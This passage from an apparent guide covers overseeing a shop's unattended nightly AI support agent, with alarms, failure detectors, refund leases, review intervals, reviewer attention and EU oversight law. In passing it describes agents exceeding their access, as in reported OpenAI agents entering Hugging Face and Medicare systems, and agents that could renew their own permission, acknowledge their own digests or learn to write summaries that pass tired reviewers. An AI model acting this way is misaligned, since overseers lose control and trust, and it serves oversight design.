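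The shop should therefore buy its dead man's switch from a different company than the one that runs the agent, and pay for it with a different card. The alarm should reach the owner by text message or phone call, because a fault in the shop's email account could both stop the agent from reading messages and block an emailed alarm. The switch can fail too, so the owner should test it once a month, in the daytime, by holding back a signal and checking that the alarm arrives.

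### Choosing the grace period

Suppose the shop has grown, and a run now takes 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the durations roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), an alarm 70 minutes after the start is three standard deviations above the average. The chance that a healthy run takes longer is

P(T > 70) = P(Z > (70 − 40) / 10) = P(Z > 3) ≈ 0.00135

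where T is the duration in minutes and Z is a standard normal variable. That is one false alarm in about 740 nights, or roughly one every two years.

Real run durations usually have a longer tail on the slow side. Tool calls limit how quickly a run can finish, but a run can take several times as long as usual when the model provider is overloaded or a weekend sale brings in 31 messages. These delays can multiply, because a slow provider delays every call and the agent makes more calls on a busy night.

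A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, has such a tail. With the same average and standard deviation, about one healthy run in 120 would take more than 70 minutes, so false alarms would be six times as frequent. To get back to one in 740, the owner would have to wait 81 minutes. Even 81 minutes could be too short. If the provider has trouble on one night in 50 and the run then takes 90 minutes, the owner gets a false alarm about every 50 nights. For a distribution of any shape with this average and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most one run in ten takes 70 minutes or longer.

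The owner can use past runs to set the grace period instead of guessing the shape of the distribution. If conditions stay the same and the grace period equals the longest of the last 100 healthy runs, the chance that the next healthy run exceeds it is about one in 101. Lowering that chance to one in 740 would take about two years of records.

It is easier to wait longer before raising an alarm about a nightly agent. Nobody will send the drafts before breakfast, so an alarm at 03:10 gains little over one at 06:45. The later alarm gives the run nearly five hours and still leaves time to act before the shop opens. During the longer wait, however, a hung run keeps using model time, which a spending cap can limit. And if the agent isn't reading the mailbox, nobody learns during the night of a message about an overheated lamp. A shop that relies on its agent to spot such messages has a reason to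 choose the shorter wait and accept an occasional false alarm.

### Telling a slow run from a dead one

A failure detector is a program that judges whether another program has crashed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies systems with no upper limit on how long a message or a step of work can take. In such a system, no wait is long enough to prove a crash, because the next message might still be on its way. Earlier researchers had proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee that programs in these systems will reach a common decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg trace this to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from one that is only "very slow".

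They proposed using detectors that make mistakes and described them by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects a process that is still working. A shop's switch would be perfectly complete if it rang the owner every night and perfectly accurate if it never rang, so a useful switch needs some of both.

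Chandra and Toueg also outlined a detector that adjusts itself. If a message arrives from a process it already suspects, the detector drops the suspicion and allows that process more time in future. The shop could likewise raise its grace period from 70 to 80 minutes after a healthy run takes 75. But if nothing shortens the period again, a few slow nights will leave the shop with a very slow alarm, so the owner should recalculate it from recent runs every few months.

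*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) defines three measures for comparing detectors. Detection time runs from the crash until the detector begins to suspect the process permanently. Mistake recurrence time is the time between one false suspicion and the next, and mistake duration is how long the detector takes to correct one. If the shop's run crashes at 02:05 and the alarm goes off at 03:10, the detection time is 65 minutes. If the machine fails at 02:41, just after a successful run, the detection time is more than 24 hours, but the shop misses only the digest before the next run is due at 02:00.

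The percentage of time a detector is right doesn't show how much trouble it causes. Chen and colleagues compare two detectors watching a healthy process. One repeatedly trusts the process for 12 units of time, then wrongly suspects it has failed for 4. The other trusts it for 3 and suspects it for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If every mistake rings the owner's phone, the owner will care more about how often mistakes happen than how long they last.

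They also found a fault in a common way of setting the alarm, in which each signal starts a timer for the next one. An early signal starts the timer early, which makes a false alarm more likely the next time. This can happen at the shop if the owner enters only a 24-hour period and a 30-minute grace time. After a run that finishes at 02:20, the next night's alarm is set for 02:50, and about one normal run in six takes longer than 50 minutes. Across all nights, the difference between two independent durations has a standard deviation of about 14 minutes, so a run takes over 30 minutes longer than the previous one, and sets off a false alarm, about once in 59 nights.

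Chen and colleagues instead fix each deadline in advance, a set interval after the signal should go out. With a fixed deadline of 03:10, the shop again has one false alarm in 740 nights under the bell curve, with the same average wait. Healthchecks also accepts cron expressions, which tie the expected time to the clock.

### A level of suspicion instead of a yes or no

The phi accrual detector, devised by Hayashibara and colleagues, produces a number that rises as the silence continues. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, from the manual of a toolkit for programs that run across many machines, gives the formula

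φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(t))

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and F(t) is the probability, estimated from earlier heartbeats, that the next one would have arrived by now. So 1 − F(t) is the chance that a healthy program would be silent for this long. Each increase of one in φ divides that chance by ten. The table applies the formula to the time since the shop's start signal, for both distributions described above.

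| Minutes since start | φ (normal) | Healthy runs that take longer | φ (lognormal) | Healthy runs that take longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 1 in 6 | 0.8 | 1 in 7 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 1 in 44 | 1.4 | 1 in 26 |
| 70 | 2.9 | 1 in 740 | 2.1 | 1 in 120 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.8 | 1 in 600 |

One advantage is that software can respond in stages. At φ = 1.5 the shop's software could add the delay to the digest, at 2 it could withdraw the refund tool, and at 3 it could send the alarm.

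φ is not the probability that the run is dead, which also depends on how often runs die. If one run in 100 fails, an alarm at 70 minutes is real about 88% of the time under the normal distribution and about 55% under the lognormal. The columns also drift apart in the range where alarms go off, so a φ from the wrong distribution can look far more certain than it should.

Apache Pekko's programs send a heartbeat every second by default, so within an hour the detector has 3,600 intervals to learn from. The shop has only one run a night, and a month of records provides almost no information about events that occur once in 740 nights. The method works better on the gaps between tool calls within a run, because 40 calls a night add up to more than a thousand a month.

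### Evidence that the work is getting done

A heartbeat proves only that the code that sends it is still running. If a separate timer had sent one every minute during leimao's endless loop, they would have looked healthy for six hours. Understanding Data's *Agents Broke the Economics of Your CI* makes a similar point about automatic software checks, where a green status proves that the sequence of checks ran but not that each check did what it should. The post also recommends an alarm for any safeguard that lets everything through when it breaks, because the broken safeguard looks the same as a working one until the bill arrives.

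The shop can make its signals more informative by tying them to finished work. During the run, the software could send the number of messages that have either a draft or a recorded reason for having none. If that number stays at four for 15 minutes, the run is probably stuck, even if the program is still active. At the end, the software should send the success signal only if the number matches the count of messages in the mailbox at the start. That would catch the agent that lost its mailbox connection, provided the software counts the messages through a separate connection. Otherwise both counts would be zero and match.

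Counting also fails if customers' messages never reach the mailbox, for instance because a faulty filter diverts them. The shop can test for this with a planted message. At 01:45, an outside program emails the shop from a test customer's address and asks when order 9999 will arrive. The order database contains that order, with a delivery date that changes every night. At 07:25, the program looks for a draft reply that gives the correct delivery date. If it finds one, the mail delivery, the agent's access to the mailbox, the order lookup, the model and the drafts folder all worked that night. On a night when no customers write, this draft is the only evidence that the agent would have answered them.

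The program has to delete the test draft afterwards and leave the planted question out of the digest's totals. It should also vary the wording and the sender's name, because the agent could treat an obvious test differently from a real complaint. The planted question doesn't test refunds. A refund test would need a payment account that moves no real money, and even a correct test refund wouldn't show that the agent judges real complaints well.

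Comparing the number of messages received in a night with the usual number requires no planted message, but it works only for a busy mailbox. If customers write independently of each other and the shop receives an average of 13 messages a night, the chance of receiving none is e^−13, or about one in 440,000, so an empty mailbox almost certainly means a fault. At an average of three messages, an empty night occurs about once every 20 nights and is only weak evidence of a fault.

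Partial failures take longer to notice. The shop averages 13 messages a night, so if the software warns the owner when five or fewer arrive, it will give a false warning about once every 93 nights. If a faulty filter diverts half the messages, the average falls to 6.5 and the warning goes off on about 37% of nights, so the owner would typically learn of the fault within two or three days. Real mailboxes are less regular than this calculation assumes, so the shop should compare Sundays with Sundays and expect false warnings on public holidays.

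### Restarting without paying twice

Software could restart the agent when an expected signal doesn't arrive. This helps after a brief network failure, but not when the budget has run out or a connection has expired. It can also do harm if the first run is still going, but slowly, because two agents would then read the same messages and issue the same refunds.

A lease is a common way to prevent this. It is a claim on a piece of work that expires unless the holder renews it. Suppose the shop uses 15-minute leases and allows three attempts a night. At 02:00 the first run takes lease number 1, valid until 02:15. The software extends the lease each time the run finishes a message. If the run stalls on the fifth message, the lease expires, and a second run takes lease number 2 and continues with the messages that have no draft. After three failed attempts, the software stops and sends the alarm.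 If runs failed by chance one time in 20, three failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 nights, so a third failure nearly always means a lasting fault, such as a message with an attachment that crashes the agent each time.

The lease alone doesn't stop the first run from resuming. The first run could check its lease at 02:14, wait for a slow reply from the model, and request a refund at 02:24, while the second run is already at work. The payment tool therefore has to check the lease as well. Each refund request carries its lease number, and once the tool has received number 2, it rejects every request with number 1.

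Chandra and Toueg describe a harsher approach in which Isis, an early system for programs on several machines, deliberately crashed any process that it wrongly suspected of having failed, so that the suspicion became true. The shop could do the same by shutting down the first run and cancelling its credentials before starting the second. Chandra and Toueg preferred designs in which a faulty detector can delay the work but can't produce a wrong result. In the shop's case, a false suspicion should at worst delay a reply, and never cause the shop to pay a customer twice.

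A restart can repeat refunds even when only one run is active at a time. Suppose the first run pays the refunds of 18, 35 and 50 euros and crashes while saving its summary. If both restarts do the same, the shop pays 309 euros instead of 103. With a nightly cap of 200 euros, the payment tool would stop at 174 euros, so the shop would lose 71 euros to duplicates instead of 206.

Refusing a second refund on the same order, as suggested earlier, would prevent these duplicates, but it would also block a customer who bought two mugs, got a refund for one, and later finds the other broken. A better rule is one refund per customer message. The payment tool stores the message's number with each refund and refuses any further refund for that number. It should ignore the amount, because a model may decide differently on its second attempt and refund the whole order after first refunding one mug.

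The hardest case is a crash between sending a refund request and recording the response. The run record then shows a request without a result, so it's unclear whether the money went out. Before trying again, the software should look up the refund with the payment provider by its message number. If the provider lists the refund, the software records it as paid. If not, the first request may still be on its way, so sending it again is safe only if the provider rejects duplicates. If it doesn't, the restarted agent should draft a holding reply and leave the refund decision to the owner.

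## How often to look, and what happens when nobody reads

A holding reply keeps the shop from paying twice, but the customer gets an answer only when the owner returns to the case. Queues and digests also work only if somebody reads them. How often the owner has to look depends on how much harm the agent can do between checks.

### Working out the review interval

The most that the agent can pay out between two reviews is

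E = a × c × n

where a is the maximum number of actions per run, c is the cap per action, and n is the number of runs between reviews. Under the shop's original limits, three unread nights allow

20 × 50 × 3 = 3,000 euros

The owner can also work out how often to look by dividing the loss they could bear by the nightly maximum. If they could bear to lose 1,000 euros, they have to look after every run under the original limits, but only every fifth day under the lower cap of 200 euros a night suggested earlier.

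| Maximum refunds per night | 1 night | 3 nights | 7 nights | 14 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| 200 euros | 200 | 600 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 70 euros | 70 | 210 | 490 | 980 |

For the two weeks in the mountains, the owner could lower the cap to 70 euros and not look at all. On a night like the Tuesday described earlier, the agent would then pay the refunds of 18 and 35 euros, and the customer owed 50 euros would have to wait. Or the owner could keep the 200-euro cap and read the digest on a phone every third day, which limits the loss to 600 euros.

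A shop whose agent starts a new run for every email needs a cap per day, because a cap per run doesn't limit the total. If each run could issue one refund of 50 euros, OpenAI's maximum of 720 event-triggered runs a day would allow 36,000 euros of refunds.

The formula gives the worst case, in which a fault starts right after a review. A fault that starts on a random night in a seven-night interval affects four nights on average, provided the owner spots it at the first review. If the fault recurs every night and the owner has a probability q of recognising it each morning, it lasts 1/q nights on average. That is 1.7 nights at the roughly 60% that people managed in Yan's experiment, and more than seven at the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed. A weekly review that reliably catches faults would therefore be better than a daily review that catches only 13.6% of them. These averages may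 be too low, because someone who overlooks a fault one morning will probably overlook it the next.

Some deadlines depend on how long data is kept rather than on money. If the shop keeps backups of its order list for seven days, the owner has to find a damaged record within a week of the damage to restore it.

### What a spot check can find

An owner without time to check everything can check a random sample. If a share p of runs is faulty, the chance that a sample of n runs contains at least one faulty run is

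1 − (1 − p)^n

With 2% of runs faulty, a sample of 30 gives

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45

More than half the time, the owner would find nothing wrong. Raising the chance of finding a problem to 95% takes 149 runs, or about five months of nightly runs at the shop.

Drafts add up faster than runs, but rare faults are still hard to find. If three of 168 drafts are faulty, the owner would need to read 106 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three. Spot checks work much better for common faults. If one draft in five is faulty, reading 14 is enough for the same chance.

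The calculation also assumes that the owner recognises every fault they see. An owner who recognises 60% of faults has only a 30% chance of catching one in 30 checks, and needs 249 checks for a 95% chance.

The owner can use the randomly chosen draft in each day's digest as the sample. Refunds are few enough to check every one.

### What a clean record proves

If the owner checks n runs and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It approximates the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the fault rate that would produce n clean checks 5% of the time. After 30 clean checks, the limit is still about one run in ten. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

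The rule holds only while the agent stays the same. If the owner has 100 clean checks but the vendor replaced the model after the eightieth, only 20 of them apply to the current model, and the limit rises from 3% to 15%. The earlier checks may still be informative, but the owner can't simply add them in. Changing the prompt has the same effect, since a new sentence about late deliveries could alter how the agent treats broken mugs. The run record should include the model's version and the exact prompt, so that the program can restart the count when either changes.

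Faults also tend to cluster. If the courier's tracking page fails one night, every draft about a delivery may be wrong that night and none the next. Thirty drafts from three nights are then closer to three independent checks than to 30. Even if all three nights are clean, 60% of nights could still be bad. Checking one draft a night for 30 nights takes the same effort and reveals more.

A clean record also doesn't protect the shop from someone looking for a weakness. If a fraudster discovers that the agent refunds anyone who mentions a lawyer, they will send more emails mentioning one than the shop received while the owner was checking.

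### Opening a digest is not reading it

An email service can report that someone opened the digest, but it usually infers this from a small image that loads with the message, and some mail programs load images automatically. Even someone who did open it may have looked only at the first line.

An acknowledgement is better evidence that the owner has read the digest. It works like a dead man's switch, except that the signal comes from the owner. The owner would soon click a "Read" button out of habit, as with other approval prompts. The shop could instead count a digest as acknowledged once the owner has made each requested decision and judged one item that the program picked at random. This takes a minute or two and adds to the spot checks.

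Acknowledging the digest should require the owner's login. The agent reads the shop's mailbox, so it could acknowledge its own work if a copy of the digest arrived there with a one-click link.

How people review can also show whether they are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. An owner who spends 20 seconds on the digest both after a quiet night and after a night with 31 messages is probably not reading it. The paper warns that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the data to rate employees, and that people may change how they review just to score well. An owner who tracks only themselves mostly avoids the first two problems.

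If the owner doesn't respond, a deputy has to. The deputy should be one named person who has agreed to specific dates, because several people with access to the digest may each assume that another is reading it. The deputy needs a login, an understanding of the refund rules, and permission to pause the agent and decide queued cases, but not to raise the limits. Handling one digest with the owner before the holiday would show whether anything is missing.

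### Permission that lapses

A deputy can also fall ill or forget, so as a last safeguard, the agent's permission can expire unless a person renews it. Each acknowledgement by the owner or the deputy resets the count in this table.

| Unacknowledged digests when a run starts | What the agent may do | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Draft replies and refund up to 200 euros a night | Owner, in the digest |
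| 2 | Draft replies and refund up to 100 euros | Owner by text message, and the deputy receives the digest |
| 3 to 6 | Draft replies only | Deputy by phone |
| 7 or more | Nothing | Owner and deputy by text message |

If nobody responds for two weeks, the agent can refund 200, 200 and 100 euros on the first three nights and nothing afterwards, for a total of 500 euros instead of 2,800.

Some existing products have a simpler version. GitHub, for example, automatically disables scheduled workflows in a public repository when the repository has had no activity for 60 days. The rule is meant to prevent unnecessary runs, and 60 days is far too long for an agent that spends money. The shop's agent could refund 12,000 euros in 60 nights, even under the lower cap.

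The rule also depends on activity, which can continue without supervision. By default, the add-on *Keepalive Workflow* makes a dummy change to a repository when the last real change is 50 days old, to keep the schedule from lapsing. An agent that could make such a change could renew its own permission in the same way.

GitHub's agentic workflows have a setting that comes closer to what the shop needs. According to GitHub's *Ephemerals*, a developer can give a workflow a deadline, such as seven days. After the deadline no new run starts, though a run already in progress finishes. Rebuilding the workflow doesn't extend the deadline unless the developer adds a renewal option to the command, so nobody renews by accident. But the developer can renew without looking at the agent's work, and the workflow stops all at once without first narrowing what the agent may do.

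The harm done by stopping an agent depends on its work. The shop loses little when the agent stops drafting, because nobody was sending the drafts. But if the agent issues three refunds a night, pausing them for 11 nights would delay about 33 customers. If 2% of those refunds would have been wrong, the pause prevents roughly 23 euros of mistakes, which is too little to justify the delays.

The lapse insures against a fault that drives refunds up to the cap every night, in which case it would save 2,300 euros. If each delayed refund costs the shop 5 euros in goodwill, the delays cost 165 euros in total, so the lapse is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault during the two weeks is above about 7%. An owner whose agent has worked well for a year might reasonably choose a slower lapse or put more effort into finding a reliable deputy.

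A stopped agent can't flag dangerous products either, so the fixed acknowledgement suggested earlier should give the number of a staffed phone line for safety problems.

### The argument that oversight erodes the overseer

The discussion so far considers only whether the supervisor reads. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that even a supervisor who does read gets worse at supervising.

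They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation. But they have to step in mainly when something rare or difficult happens, which is when they most need both. With AI agents, people mostly approve work that others would once have done by hand, so they have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives. At the shop, an owner who hasn't answered a complaint for a year may no longer notice that a polite draft misses the customer's point.

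Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review less likely.

The evidence for these effects is mixed in quality. The position paper draws on reviews of students using chat systems, early measurements of brain activity during essay writing, interviews with developers, and personal accounts by people who found supervising agents dull. Little of this evidence comes from following people who supervise agents over a long period. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. That is a good reason to expect a harder problem,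 but it doesn't show how quickly or how far anyone's skill declines.

Mitchell and colleagues also conclude that people must assess an agent's actions in real time, which challenges digests more directly. Agents can combine actions in ways that nobody can list in advance, so testing before deployment can't cover every failure. Reviewing only the outputs misses errors, and some errors are serious or irreversible.

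Taken literally, this rules out unattended agents, since nobody at the shop is awake at 02:10. Like the earlier objection to morning reviews, the argument is strong for irreversible actions and weak for staged drafts. The paper's own remedies include limiting what an agent may do without approval and reviewing finished work in batches.

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take a company to discover what its agents have done. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. In the other incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August.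 Neither incident involved a personal scheduled task, and two cases can't establish a typical delay. At the shop, the nine days from 11 to 20 July would mean nine runs and up to 1,800 euros.

### Why people miss rare errors

Supervising a well-behaved agent is also difficult because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people searching images became strikingly inaccurate when the target was rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

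*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying one was present. This shift was large (Hedges' g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), but people's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. So an owner who has read 100 correct drafts may still be able to recognise a wrong one, but be more inclined to assume it is fine.

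The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reminds them how rare targets are. The shop's owner seldom gets such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people respond faster when targets are rare, and many of the misses are hasty responses that they can correct if given the chance. In later searches of realistic luggage X-rays, letting people correct their responses did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets more often. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of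 60 people, attributes most misses to attention drifting away from the task.

None of these experiments involved a digest. Their participants made hundreds of quick judgements about images, while the shop's owner reads about 15 items a day and can open the evidence for each. Still, the results are consistent with those of Anthropic's testers, who had far fewer errors to catch than Yan's participants and missed a larger share of them.

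### Planted errors, rotation and manual work

If people miss errors because they rarely see any, the software can plant some. Airport security in many countries does this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners immediately when they spot one. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the principle with students who searched for a letter T among Ls (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Only 10% of the 250 real trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, people found 76% of the real targets when extra targets were planted, up from 68%.

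The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. When students searched for two letters and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. This suggests that planting refunds with the wrong amount won't help the shop's owner notice a refund to the wrong customer, so the planted errors need to vary.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen.

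At the shop, a program could add one invented refund to the digest each week, such as one for a customer who had asked for a new mug. The refund would appear only in the digest and not count toward the totals, and the program would reveal it as soon as the owner had finished. One planted error a week among about 100 items is a much lower rate than the one planted trial for every five real ones that Becker and colleagues used, so it probably won't make errors seem common. The program can still measure whether the owner is reading, although slowly. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an owner who catches five planted errors in a row could still be missing up to 45% of them.

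A missed planted error should have a consequence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. The shop could also halve the refund cap until the owner catches the next one.

They also recommend rotating between people, or between doing a task with and without AI. The owner and the deputy could take alternate weeks, so that each gets a rest and one person's habits don't hide the same fault for months. In a one-person shop, this may be too much to ask of a deputy who is doing a favour.

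The owner can do periodic manual checks without anyone else's help. One morning a month, they could answer all the new messages before looking at the agent's drafts, then compare the two. Writing first prevents the drafts from influencing the owner's judgement, and the exercise keeps the owner in practice. At 13 messages a time, this would produce 156 comparisons a year. If none showed a fault and nothing had changed, the rule of three would put the fault rate below 2%, though the comparisons would cover only 12 nights.

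Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but do not test them. It is unknown whether an hour of manual work a month is enough to preserve someone's judgement.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A support agent that issues small refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applications overnight could.

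Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
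- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 concerns deployers, the organisations that use the systems. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, summarises Article 26(2) as requiring them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deputy who receives the digest but can't pause the agent would not meet that standard.

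These duties do not apply yet. An annotated copy of *Article 14* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

Article 14 sets no review interval and does not specify whether someone must watch the system as it runs or may review its work later. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much, since even participants warned beforehand in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left most hidden defects in place. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but rarely addressing whether a person can keep doing it.
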